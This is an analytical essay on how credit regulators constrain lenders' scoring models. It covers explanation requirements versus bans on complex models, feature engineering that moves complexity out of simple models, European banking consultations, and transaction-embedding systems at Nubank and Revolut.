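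Write $f_L$ for the lender's ideal score, $f_R$ for the regulator's, and $x_T$ for the inputs of the simple model. If the two sides disagree about how to score applicants, the regulator does better by allowing complex models, subject to an explanation, exactly when

$$\min_\beta \mathrm{E}\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-\beta\cdot x_S)^2\big] < \min_\beta \mathrm{E}\big[(f_R(x)-\beta\cdot x_T)^2\big].$$

A ban on complex models is worthwhile when the disagreement between the lender and the regulator that the explanation fails to reveal outweighs the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple model cannot express. This is more likely when the disagreement is large or hard to detect, and when a simple model comes close to what the regulator wants. If the lender and the regulator agree about every applicant's risk and differ only over which applicants matter most, a ban only does harm, because a flexible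 model can be right about all the applicants at once.

An example adapted from theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the choice of explanation matters. Half of all applicants have a past default, which lowers their chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. Independently of past default, 30 per cent have a home-equity line, a credit facility secured on their house. The lender, averaging over good and bad years, finds that a home-equity line raises the chance of repayment by 5 points. The regulator, worried about recessions, wants it to count as lowering that chance by 10 points, but agrees with the lender on everything else.

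If the regulator bans all but one input, it will keep past default, and the score will miss the regulator's ideal by 4.6 points (the root of the average squared miss). If it allows both inputs but checks only an explanation of how the score treats past default, which accounts for most of the variation in scores, the lender's treatment of home-equity lines goes unchecked and the miss is 6.9 points. If the explanation covers home-equity lines instead, the miss is zero. The ban therefore does better than an explanation of the wrong input but worse than an explanation of the right one. This ranking also depends on how far the lender and regulator disagree. If the lender had counted home-equity lines against people by 5 points, compared with the regulator's 10, checking only past default would have produced a miss of 2.3 points, less than the ban's 4.6.

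Blattner and colleagues call an explanation targeted if it uses the variables that best account for the disagreement between lender and regulator. Most explanation tools are designed to summarise a model's average behaviour, so they may leave out what concerns the regulator. If the concern is a gap between racial groups, the explanation should use the variables that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict default.

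### The credit bureau test

Blattner and colleagues then applied the game to real data, about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80 per cent of the files for training and the rest for testing. The task was to predict from 518 variables who would default within two years. The lender used boosted trees on all 518 variables, which did not include race. The regulator wanted the average scores of minority and other applicants to be closer. The data did not record race directly, so the economists inferred it from names and addresses. Both the explanations and the simple model used five variables.

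Blattner and colleagues report these results on the test files in the latest version of their paper, posted in May 2024. The approval gap is how much more often the lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants if it approved everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 per cent.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Average score gap (points) | Mean squared error |
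|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general explanation | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-input model, lender sets weights | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input model, regulator sets weights | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

For comparison, giving everybody the average prediction would produce an error of about 0.130.

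The simple model reduced the approval gap by 3.55 percentage points when the regulator set the weights and by 2.76 when the lender did, so simplicity alone removed well over half of the gap. The paper's introduction says the model reduced the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but 1.00 is the gap that remained with the regulator's weights. The targeted explanation still left a smaller approval gap, but the regulator's simple model had the smaller gap in average scores, 3.5 points against 4.0.

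The main objection to the simple models is that they are less accurate. Blattner and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression to all 518 variables, and its error was 0.0959, close to the trees' 0.0934. Cutting the inputs to five raised the error to 0.1103, so about 85 per cent of the loss in accuracy came from discarding variables and only 15 per cent from giving up trees. The test shows that five bureau variables are too few, but not that using a linear final model reduces accuracy much.

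In a second test, the regulator cared only about a model's error in a recession. Blattner and colleagues simulated a recession using 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would otherwise. Without an explanation requirement, the trees had a slightly higher recession error (0.1778) than the simple model the regulator would have dictated (0.1752). With a requirement, they were clearly better than the simple model, with an error of 0.1564 for the general explanation and 0.1555 for the targeted one. Targeting the explanation reduced the error only slightly more because many of the same records of past trouble predict both ordinary default and sensitivity to a recession.

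Blattner and colleagues conclude that complex models with suitable explanations leave both sides better off. In the recession test, whether that holds depends on which simple model they are compared with. With the lender's weight of 20 per cent on the recession, the trees' error is 0.130 under one explanation and 0.131 under the other. The simple model the regulator would dictate has an error of 0.142, but the one the lender would choose has an error of 0.123. A lender might therefore prefer a rule that demanded only a simple form and left the weights alone.

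### If the lender can build its own inputs

All of this assumes that the simple model's inputs come from a fixed list of 518. Blattner and colleagues do not consider a lender that creates its own inputs, but that case takes only a little algebra to work out.

Suppose the regulator allows five inputs and dictates their weights, and the lender may fill the fifth slot with a feature $h(x)$ that it builds itself. The score is

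$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_4x_4 + w\,h(x).$$

The lender wants $s(x)$ to equal its own ideal, $f_L(x)$. Whatever the regulator's weights are, provided that $w$ isn't zero, it can set

$$h(x) = \frac{f_L(x) - \beta_0 - \beta_1x_1 - \dots - \beta_4x_4}{w},$$

and the score is then $f_L(x)$. The fifth feature cancels everything the regulator did with the other four. In the credit bureau test, the outcome would move from the bottom row of the table to the top one: an approval gap of 4.55 points instead of 1.00. The regulator would still be looking at a five-line model with weights of its own choosing.

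The outcome changes if the lender must hand over the feature before the regulator sets the weights. If the lender hands over its ideal score, the regulator can set $w$ to 1 and use the other four weights to correct that score. This produces the same result as an explanation requirement on those four variables. It gives the regulator some control, though much less than a readable model would.

If a lender can choose features freely enough to deliver its own ideal score through a simple model, the regulator's loss under a ban, the right-hand side of the earlier inequality, becomes $\mathrm{E}[(f_L(x)-f_R(x))^2]$, the whole of the disagreement. The left-hand side, the loss under an explanation requirement, can never be larger than that, because even an explanation that reveals nothing leaves the regulator no worse off. So a ban that covers only the final model never beats an explanation requirement,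 however deep the conflict of interest. In the home-equity example, the ban's miss would rise from 4.6 points to 6.9, the same as under the badly aimed explanation.

The explanation requirement still works because it applies to the lender's finished scores. The regulator regresses those scores on variables from the file, so the result depends only on $f(x)$, not on how the lender divides the computation between $h$ and $g$. The regulator must itself take the variables from the records, because a regression on features the lender built would bring the problem back.

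A rule on the form of the model is cheap to enforce. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares rules that apply before a firm trains its model, after training but before use, and after use. It favours testing the trained model before use, because restrictions set in advance are rigid and judging a lender by its actual defaults may punish it for bad luck. But it accepts that such tests can be expensive when the regulator needs the training data and has to evaluate a complicated process, whereas checking that a model belongs to a fixed set of simple functions may cost little. If the examiner checks only the final model, part of that saving comes from not checking $h$.

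### What simplification does to disadvantaged applicants

A truly simple model can also harm applicants. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider any institution, such as a lender or a college, that ranks applicants by a score and accepts the top share. They assume that applicants who match on all other features have the same true quality whatever their group, but that members of a disadvantaged group less often have the features that go with high quality. They define a simple score as one that sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes some features and ignores the rest, as in a short decision tree, and gives everyone in a cell its average quality.

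In a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants with short credit files, 100 belong to an advantaged group and 100 to a disadvantaged one. Sixty people in the advantaged group and 40 in the disadvantaged group pay their rent on time. In both groups, 80 per cent of those who pay on time repay their loans, compared with 60 per cent of those who don't. A model that ignores rent gives all 200 applicants the same score, 70 per cent.

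Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple score, some more complex score does at least as well at every acceptance rate, and strictly better at some, on both the average quality of those accepted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. In the example, the lender could rank the 40 disadvantaged applicants with good rent records above the other 160. If it had 40 loans for these 200 applicants, the expected repayment rate would rise from 70 to 80 per cent, and all the loans would go to disadvantaged applicants instead of half.

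They also prove that simplification gives the institution a reason to use group membership against the disadvantaged. When the model ignores rent, advantaged applicants repay 72 per cent of the time and disadvantaged applicants 68 per cent. A lender that cared only about repayment would then want to use group membership to rank the disadvantaged lower. If the model included rent records, the lender would have no use for that information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in laws that stopped American employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial disparities in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

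The first of these results is not a general argument for complexity. The better rule in the example uses group membership, which American lenders may not do if the group is racial. If the lender added rent records and ranked everyone by them, the first 40 loans would still go to people who repay 80 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the recipients, on average, would be disadvantaged, down from half. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups need not be legally protected. They could reflect geography or past schooling, which selection processes often take into account. Still, the credit bureau test gave a similar result to the example. The unconstrained trees had a larger gap than either simple model, and trees did better on approvals only once the regulator had told the lender what to correct.

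Their definition of simplicity also covers the whole path from records to score. A one-input regression on a black box's output is not simple in their sense, because it separates everybody whom the black box separates. A lender that moves complexity into its features can therefore avoid the harm they describe, but then the regulator does not get the transparency that was the point of the rule. (Ordinary scorecards fit the definition only loosely. They do ignore most features, but their points add up across the remaining ones, so a score need not equal the average for people with that combination of answers.)

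### What interpretable models need from their features

Simple rules also cost firms money. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* on Walter Zhang, who studies algorithmic decision-making, describes algorithms that can choose when to offer shoppers a discount on something they have been browsing. Nobody fully understands how these algorithms work, and a rejected credit card applicant would not accept that as an answer. But a firm that switches to a rule people can follow gives up the extra profit it would have made with the best complex rule. If it instead used machine learning to sort its customers into segments and then applied a simple rule to each segment, it would keep some of that profit and also some of the opacity.

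Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that simple models must be much less accurate. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues built an inherently interpretable model for about 10,000 applications for home-equity lines, using 23 features from credit bureau data. The model groups related features into subscales, scores each one, and combines the scores into an overall risk. Where it makes sense, risk can only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases, and a user can follow every step on screen. Chen and colleagues report evidence that models of this kind "may not lose accuracy" compared with black boxes if they are designed carefully. The data came from FICO, the credit scoring company, whose experts gave the model an award.

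The bureau data support Rudin on accuracy. On all 518 variables, Blattner and colleagues' logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for boosted trees. But a person could hardly work through a regression with 518 inputs, and those inputs were far from raw records. They included the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent, the number of accounts that had ever been 60 or more days late, and whether a value was missing for the "bankcard balance magnitude algorithm". Much of the processing that a complex model might otherwise have done was finished before the data reached any of the models.

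Chen and colleagues' model has 23 inputs, few enough to read, but one is an "External Risk Estimate". The name suggests that an outside firm had already computed this score. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 risk points, and one with an estimate of 81 or more gets −1.094. Anyone can trace those points to the final prediction, but the model doesn't show how the estimate was calculated.

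Rudin's position therefore depends heavily on the features being meaningful, which requires both that they contain enough information for a simple model to do well and that people can understand them. A debt-to-income ratio can meet both requirements. An embedding might be informative but unintelligible. The date of each card payment is easy to understand, but it is nearly useless until somebody summarises the dates, and the work that makes a feature informative can also make it harder to understand.

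Rudin's approach already limits $h$ by requiring meaningful features, so the composition argument does not refute it. The argument does count against a rule based on this approach that requires a simple final model but not meaningful features. A regulator that required both would have to decide which features are meaningful, and could start with the External Risk Estimate.

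## Engineered features that carry curves and interactions

Logistic regression on raw data misses curves and interactions (cases where the effect of one feature depends on another), so developers have long built both into the features.

### How one weight can follow a curve

In an invented example, a lender sorts 3,000 past borrowers by how much of their card limits they use. Heavy users default most often, but people who never use their cards default slightly more often than moderate users, perhaps because the lender knows less about them.

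| Card use | Borrowers | Defaults | Weight of evidence | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 0.16 | −3.18 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 20 | 0.87 | −3.89 |
| Heavy | 1,000 | 80 | −0.57 | −2.44 |

A weight on the raw percentage can only make risk rise throughout or fall throughout, so it must get at least one group wrong. Replacing the percentage with the weight of evidence solves the problem. Write $d_k$ and $r_k$ for the numbers of defaulters and repayers in bin $k$, and $D$ and $R$ for the totals. Then

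$$\ln\frac{d_k}{r_k} = \ln\frac{D}{R} - \ln\frac{r_k/R}{d_k/D}.$$

The last term is the bin's weight of evidence. The term before it is the log-odds of default for all borrowers together, here ln(140/2,860), or −3.02. A logistic regression with this one feature therefore gets a constant of −3.02 and a weight of −1, and it reproduces all three default rates exactly. (With several features the weights usually move away from −1, because the features partly repeat each other's information.)

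The curve is now in the table of bins. The regression weight is −1, as it is for every feature binned this way and used alone, so it shows nothing about card use. The model has only one weight, but the lender estimated three default rates to build it, and with 20 bins it could follow almost any shape. Some of that shape would be noise, because in a bin of 100 borrowers, one default more or less can change the weight of evidence by 0.7, nearly as much as the gap between moderate users and non-users in the table.

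Still, binning is among the least harmful ways to move complexity into features, because the bins appear in the points table. An examiner can see there that non-users score worse than moderate users and ask why.

### An interaction in a single flag

Binning treats each feature separately, so it cannot help when two features matter only in combination. Suppose another lender has four groups of 1,000 borrowers, with these numbers of defaults:

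| | Old account | Young account |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 20 | 20 |
| High card use | 20 | 200 |

High card use and a young account raise the risk of default only when they occur together. A scorecard with one line for card use and one for account age can't represent this, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds for high use whatever the age of the account. Its best fit predicts about 6 defaults among low users with old accounts, 34 in each of the two mixed groups and 186 among high users with young accounts.

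An interaction flag is a feature that equals 1 when several conditions hold together and 0 otherwise. If the lender adds a flag for high use on a young account, it can drop the other two lines:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.89 + 2.51 \times \text{flag}.$$

The constant is ln(20/980), the log-odds in each of the three safe groups. The log-odds in the fourth group are ln(200/800), or −1.39. The flag's weight is the difference between these two values, so the model fits all four groups exactly.

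The improvement would not show up in the AUC, which is 0.78 for both models, because both rank the fourth group as the riskiest and the other three groups are equally risky. But the flag could matter a great deal to applicants. If the lender refused everyone with a predicted default rate above 3 per cent, it would turn away 3,000 of these 4,000 people using the two-line scorecard, but only 1,000 using the model with the flag. The 2,000 people refused only under the scorecard default 2 per cent of the time.

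This flag is also easy to read, and "high balances on a recently opened account" would make a decent reason code. Finding such a flag is difficult because ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations of answers, too many for an analyst to check by hand. Developers therefore either rely on experience or use an algorithm to search.

### Flags taken from decision trees

A decision tree suits this search well. On the 4,000 borrowers above, it might first split by card use. Splitting the high users again by account age separates a group with 200 defaults from one with 20, while splitting the low users does not help. The path "high use, then young account" is the flag. A developer can turn each useful path through a tree into a yes-or-no feature, give these features to a logistic regression and discard the tree.

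*Credit-Risk Models Based on Machine Learning* (Folpmers and Torn, 2021), by two consultants at Deloitte Netherlands, describes how this works for mortgages. A tree might find that risk jumps when the loan exceeds 80 per cent of the property's value. It might also combine conditions, such as a rural borrower and a loan between 60 and 80 per cent of the value. An automatic procedure then builds the logistic regression, adding whichever feature helps most at each step. Folpmers and Torn wrote that such hybrids were becoming more popular but gave no figures. Three months later, *The Rise of Machine Learning in IRB Models* (Folpmers, 2021) listed selecting or combining variables for a traditional logistic regression as one of three main uses of machine learning in banks' credit risk work.

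The list of candidate features can grow about thirtyfold, from 50 to 1,500 in Folpmers and Torn's example. A search that large will turn up some features that look useful only by chance. If all 1,500 were worthless, about 15 would still pass a statistical test with a 1 per cent false positive rate. Folpmers and Torn therefore want developers to repeat the tree-building and feature selection on different subsets of the data and check that the same features keep appearing. They also warn that features found in pre-2020 data do not capture pandemic risk, which human experts could add more easily.

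Penalised logistic tree regression turns this idea into a complete method. *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues, 2022) proposed it, and *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) sets out the steps. For each original feature, the developer grows a tree with one split and turns it into a flag that equals 1 above the threshold. For each pair of features, a tree with two splits gives another flag, which equals 1 when the more informative feature is below its threshold and the other is above its own. In the four-group example, with account age as the first split, the flag for the pair is the one the lender needed. With 50 original features, there are up to 1,325 candidates: the 50 originals, 50 single-split flags and 1,225 flags for pairs.

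The developer then fits a logistic regression to all the candidates at once, with a penalty that discourages large weights. With the penalty known as the adaptive lasso, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln L(\theta) + \lambda\sum_j a_j\,|\theta_j|,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the $n$ past outcomes under the weights $\theta$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $a_j$ is larger for features that looked weak in a preliminary fit. This form of penalty can push a weight all the way to zero, which removes the feature from the model.

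Dumitrescu and colleagues found the method significantly more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and competitive with random forests, both in simulations and on four real credit datasets. Schwartz and colleagues found that it predicted less well than boosted trees on a large set of American consumer loans.

Dumitrescu and colleagues write that lenders still use logistic regression mainly because financial regulators' requirements rule out models as hard to interpret as random forests. Their method therefore uses trees to build the features and keeps a logistic regression as the final model, a form regulators accept. This deliberately moves complexity into the features, but it doesn't conceal it, because every step is published. The method is a proposal by researchers, not evidence of what lenders have done.

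### How readable these features are

Folpmers and Torn defend tree-made features by arguing that people can break each one down into its conditions, and that the hybrid keeps as much of logistic regression's explainability as possible. This seems right for a flag with two conditions. An applicant can understand "rural area, and a loan between 60 and 80 per cent of the property's value", though they may still want to know why it counts against them.

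The argument is stronger still when an algorithm only chooses features. If it picks the debt-to-income ratio from a list of 500 candidates, that ratio is just as readable as if an analyst had chosen it. Much of lenders' machine learning before the final model may be of this kind, and counting it as hidden complexity overstates the problem. However, an outsider can't see why the algorithm left out the other 499 candidates.

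The trees become harder to read as they get deeper. A tree two levels deep can give at most four predictions and use three variables, while a tree ten levels deep can give up to 1,024 predictions and use 1,023 variables, according to the *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works towards common rules for bank supervision. A flag taken from the bottom of the deeper tree would be a list of ten conditions. A person could check whether an applicant met all ten, but would struggle to explain why they belonged together.

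Many short flags cause a different problem. If 60 remain after the penalty and 12 involve income, each flag is clear but the effect of income is spread across those 12. To work out how a pay rise would affect a particular applicant, a reader has to check each of the 12 against the rest of the applicant's file.

Folpmers and Torn also ask whether it is fair to count a "highly-synthetic parameter as only one", and it usually isn't. In the four-group example, the model with the flag is more accurate than the two-line scorecard and counts as simpler, because it has one weight instead of two. But the flag also contains two thresholds and the decision to combine them, and if an algorithm found these in the data, they were fitted just as the weight was. Folpmers and Torn report that in some applications the hybrid uses fewer variables than an ordinary logistic regression but has about the same AUC,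 so the lender gains little except a shorter list of variables.

The EBA concedes that there is no clear line between simple and advanced models. It gives the example of a linear regression that becomes steadily harder to follow as the developer adds squares and higher powers of the variables. The final model is still a weighted sum, so all the extra difficulty comes from the inputs.

### The BBVA mortgages

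Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018), two of whom worked for the data unit of the Spanish bank BBVA, describe this practice in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*. They explain that regulators want access to a model's coefficients and want the importance of its variables to match what experts know, which is one reason banks use logistic regression. Experts usually add the missing curves and interactions beforehand by creating new variables. Finding a valid set takes trial and error, which is expensive and delays the model's launch. The new variables often reflect complicated relations among the original ones, so the regression becomes much harder to interpret and the pipeline is no longer what Lipton calls decomposable.

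This is nearly the full displacement argument, including the cause. But it is the researchers' account of normal practice rather than a finding, and they did not compare models built with and without regulatory pressure.

Unceta and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,328 mortgages in Mexico, from applications that BBVA recorded in 2015. The borrowers were not existing customers, and 1,025 of them repaid. The researchers imitated the bank's usual process by computing four new variables from the 19 original attributes. They used these four, plus age and an attribute called "economy level", in a logistic regression. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the loans and measured the share of correct predictions on the rest.

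| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw attributes | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Four engineered variables and two others | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | All 19 raw attributes | 0.79 |
| Decision-tree copy of the engineered pipeline | Raw attributes | 0.71 |
| Decision-tree copy of the boosted trees | Raw attributes | 0.739 |
| Predicting "repays" for everyone | None | 0.77 |

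The last row is not in the paper but follows from the share of borrowers who repaid, which was 77 per cent. The regression on raw attributes did worse than a rule that predicts repayment for every applicant, and the engineered features only brought it level with that rule. The test set had about 266 loans, so the improvement from 0.72 to 0.77 amounts to about 13 loans, and the boosted trees beat the rule by about five.

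Accuracy is also a poor measure of a credit model. A lender does not approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50 per cent, and a model that ranks applicants well can be valuable even if it is no more accurate than the trivial rule. Unceta and colleagues did not report an AUC. Their paper is evidence that people in a bank saw engineered features as normal and as a threat to interpretability, but it can't show how much those features improve predictions.

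They built the copies to make the inputs readable again. They generated a million artificial applicants by drawing attributes at random from across the range of possible values, then recorded how the original system classified each one. They trained a decision tree on these results to predict the decision directly from the raw attributes. Explanations of the engineered pipeline's decisions could then refer to the applicant's original attributes instead of the four constructed variables.

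The idea is attractive because the copy covers the feature-building as well as the regression, but over 100 runs the copies were on average less accurate than both the systems they imitated and the trivial rule. Most applicants drawn evenly across 19 attributes don't resemble anyone who would apply, so much of the tree is fitted to cases that don't matter. Unceta and colleagues acknowledge that covering the space becomes harder as the number of attributes grows. They also set no limit on the size of the trees, and a tree grown freely on a million points can become too large for anyone to follow.

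### Choosing features with a black box, and learning curves inside the model

Schwartz and colleagues trained boosted trees on 87 features, using data from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to each other until 2020. They used the trees only to decide which features a readable model should have, so the final system contained no black box.

They ranked the features with SHAP, a common explanation tool based on a game-theory method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For each applicant, SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to those already included, averaged over every possible order of adding them. In practice the software uses shortcuts, because there are far too many orders to try them all. Using more than the ten highest-ranked features brought no substantial improvement.

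The ten features are mostly things a loan officer would ask about: the loan amount, income, debt relative to income, whether the applicant rents or has a mortgage, and whether the loan is meant to pay off credit cards or combine other debts. Two less obvious features are whether the length of employment is missing and whether the applicant lives in New York. The highest-ranked feature is a FICO score, which is itself the output of a model.

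The boosted trees probably contributed little here. Schwartz and colleagues also ranked the features by their weights in an ordinary logistic regression, and nine of the top ten were the same. A lender could therefore have produced almost the same list from these data without the boosted trees.

The readable model that did best was an explainable boosting machine, which predicts with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

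$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

Training starts with a tiny tree that uses only the first feature to correct the model's current errors. Another tree does the same with the second feature, and so on through the list. This cycle repeats for up to ten thousand rounds. Each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives a single curve, which the developer can plot and could show to a customer. The model can also include terms for pairs of features, $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$, which serve the same purpose as interaction flags.

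Like an explainable boosting machine, a scorecard with binned features is a sum of curves. Each of the scorecard's curves is a step function, $f_j(x_j) = w_j \times \text{WoE}_j(x_j)$, whose steps someone chose before training. The explainable boosting machine learns its steps during training. A rule that allowed only logistic regression would therefore forbid the explainable boosting machine but permit a scorecard that could give nearly identical scores. A lender could comply by entering the machine's learned curves as features in a logistic regression, just as it could with boosted trees. A regulator that accepted explainable boosting machines would remove that reason for putting curves into the features.

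It is less certain whether these models save developers much work. Schwartz and colleagues filled in missing values with averages and turned categories into yes-or-no columns, but did not bin variables or build flags. With all 87 features, the explainable boosting machine reached an AUC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for boosted trees and 0.665 for logistic regression. It therefore needed no hand-made curves to match the other two. But logistic regression did almost as well on the same inputs, which suggests that the data contained few useful curves. The researchers also did not try very hard to tune the boosted trees, so the result isn't good evidence that explainable boosting machines are more accurate. A proper test would compare an explainable boosting machine with a scorecard that an experienced analyst had binned by hand, and record how long each took to build.

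One pair term implied, implausibly, that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, although the separate curves for income and loan size both made sense. Adding the nine pairs the researchers tried improved the F1 score, a measure of how well a model picks out defaulters, by at most 0.4 per cent. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that lenders may sometimes leave interactions out. The four-group example, where only the interaction mattered, is an extreme case, and interactions may help lenders much less in real data.

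### What banks told the European Banking Authority

The EBA asked the industry directly in its 2021 discussion paper on machine learning in IRB models. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) summarises the answers. Only 14 respondents replied, three of them confidentially. Eight were associations and six were individual institutions and advisory firms. An association can speak for many banks, so the sample is broader than it sounds, but it can't be used to calculate the share of banks that follow a given practice. The EBA urges caution, and it often does not separate what banks were doing from what they intended to do.

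The consultation closed in February 2022, so the answers are also almost five years old, and banks have adopted more AI since then. Schwartz and colleagues cite a November 2024 EBA report in which 54 per cent of European banks used AI for credit scoring or assessing creditworthiness, though that figure is not specific to capital models.

Respondents said they used random forests and boosted trees to select risk drivers, the supervisors' term for features. They also described machine learning that transforms new data, fills in missing values or ranks borrowers by risk. Most banks still calculated capital with some form of regression, according to the EBA.

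The published responses show that firms used machine learning much more often to select features than to build them. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for large banks, wrote in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* (2022) that members often used machine learning to select variables for capital models. It said this was more efficient and made the choices less subjective. It listed generating features with machine learning separately, among the things firms would consider "if there was some regulatory assurance". Outside capital models, some members already used machine learning to create new variables, for instance from transaction data.

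This fits poorly with the displacement argument. If strict rules for final models pushed machine-made complexity into features, capital models should contain the most of it, because their rules are the strictest. AFME describes the opposite, with banks building more machine-made features where they had more freedom. Uncertainty about what supervisors would accept seems to have discouraged machine learning in features as well as in final models. However, AFME was lobbying for clearer rules and had an interest in saying that uncertainty held its members back, so its account should be treated with some caution. The consultation also covered only machine learning, so it would not have captured an analyst at BBVA building variables by trial and error.

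The French Banking Federation (FBF) reported a similar pattern in its answers to the same questions. Its members did not generally use sophisticated machine learning in capital models, because it was hard to interpret and implement and they did not know what the regulator would accept. When they did use it, it was mainly to select features and rank risk. The federation mentioned one model that built its features from a "pseudo social network" and had been hard to implement and validate. It did not say what linked the people in the network or whether the model was used for capital. Such a feature would be far harder to explain to an applicant than a flag for high card use on a young account.

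Like the ECB, the EBA gives banks a mild reason to confine machine learning to the features. Its discussion paper says that "less focus is required" where a traditional model uses risk drivers that come from machine learning. But a footnote applies the EBA's recommendations to any module that uses machine learning to rank risk, even if simpler techniques produce the rest of the rating. A loan-to-value threshold found by a tree would presumably get the lighter treatment, while a boosted-tree score that enters a regression looks much more like a module. The EBA does not say when a risk driver becomes a module, so a bank with several hundred tree-derived flags could argue that they are either.

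The EBA warns banks to take extra care to avoid using a score from one machine learning model as an input to another where this could create feedback loops. It does not describe such a loop, but one could arise if a bank cut the credit limits of customers with high risk scores from its first model. Their balances would then take up a larger share of their limits, so the first model would score them as riskier still, and that score would enter a second model as if it were new information about the customer. Even if the second model were a plain logistic regression with every weight visible, the weights would not reveal the loop.

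## Neural network outputs used as features

Some lenders use features that can't be defined in a sentence, unlike a flag such as "high balances on a recently opened account". AFME's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* mentions an institution that rates large companies partly by using a machine learning sub-model to assess the text of annual reports. Supervisors had approved the rating system for calculating capital, so they presumably knew about the sub-model.

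AFME's brief description doesn't specify what kind of model combines the sub-model's output with a company's financial figures. The sub-model may not be a neural network, since the techniques AFME's members used include latent Dirichlet allocation. This older method describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.

A regression can't take a paragraph as an input, so a bank that wants to use the text of annual reports needs a step that turns words into numbers, whether or not a rule limits its final model. *CreditARF* (2025) used language models to extract features from annual reports and combined them with financial data. This improved the predictions of several rating models. All of these models were neural networks, so the features weren't extracted to keep the final model simple.

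### From a list of payments to a list of numbers

Bank transactions present a similar problem, because one customer may have twenty and another twenty thousand. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) explains how Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, handles this. The bank's system, nuFormer, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

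First, they break each transaction into tokens, the units that the network processes. A pharmacy purchase on Friday 5 June would become one token for money going out, one for which of 21 bands the amount falls into, one each for the month, the day and the weekday, and several for pieces of the description. A transaction takes about 14 tokens, so the network's limit of 2,048 tokens allows roughly 150 transactions.

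Next, they train the network to predict each token from those before it, which requires no information about who defaulted. At the last token, the network computes a list of numbers that depends on the whole sequence. This list is the customer's embedding. It has 1,024 entries in Nubank's larger network, which has 330 million weights.

The lender can then add the entries $z_1, \dots, z_{1024}$ to a logistic regression alongside its ordinary features, each with its own weight. In boosted trees, one split can test whether $z_{412}$ is above 0.3 and another whether utilisation is above 60 per cent. Alternatively, the lender can add a few more layers to the network and train it on past defaults to output a single predicted probability. The lender can then bin that number in a scorecard like any other feature.

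An applicant with bank statements could check an engineered feature such as "average card spending over the last 90 days", though it may be tedious to compute. By contrast, the only full definition of $z_{412}$ is the network itself. The lender could replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their sum and difference and refit the regression, and every applicant would get the same probability as before. Nobody could say which pair was the natural one, whereas anyone would notice if a lender replaced income and debt with two mixtures of them.

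A single predicted number is easier to describe, since it means "chance of default, judging by card transactions". But a lender who cites it tells the applicant little more than that they failed to reach the qualifying score, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason.

### What Nubank, Revolut and Sberbank built

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system from Revolut, a British financial technology company. *E.T.-RNN* (Babaev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier one from researchers mostly at the AI laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. The gains below are relative, so a 1.25 per cent gain would raise an AUC of 0.800 to 0.810.

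| System | Inputs | Final model | Gain in AUC | Role in lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer (Braithwaite and colleagues) | Transactions and 291 other features, including bureau scores | Neural network trained together with the transformer | 1.25% over boosted trees on the 291 features | Credit decisions for over 100 million customers |
| Nubank's alternative (Braithwaite and colleagues) | The same | Boosted trees | 0.97% over the same baseline | Test on past data |
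| PRAGMA, fine-tuned (Ostroukhov and colleagues) | Transactions, app use, trading, messages and customer profile | The network itself, with small adjustments | 12.4% over Revolut's existing model | Test on past data |
| PRAGMA, embedding only (Ostroukhov and colleagues) | The same | Logistic regression | About 10.7% over Revolut's existing model | Test on past data |
| E.T.-RNN (Babaev and colleagues) | Card transactions only | Linear last layer of a neural network | Ahead of boosted trees on nearly 7,000 features | One-month trial on tens of thousands of applicants |

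(The 10.7 per cent follows from two figures that Revolut gives. The fine-tuned network beat the existing model by 12.4 per cent and the logistic regression by 1.5 per cent, and 1.124/1.015 is about 1.107.)

Revolut's gains are not comparable with Nubank's, though they look ten times as large. Nubank started from a strong production model whose inputs included bureau scores. Revolut withholds its absolute results as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how good its existing model was.

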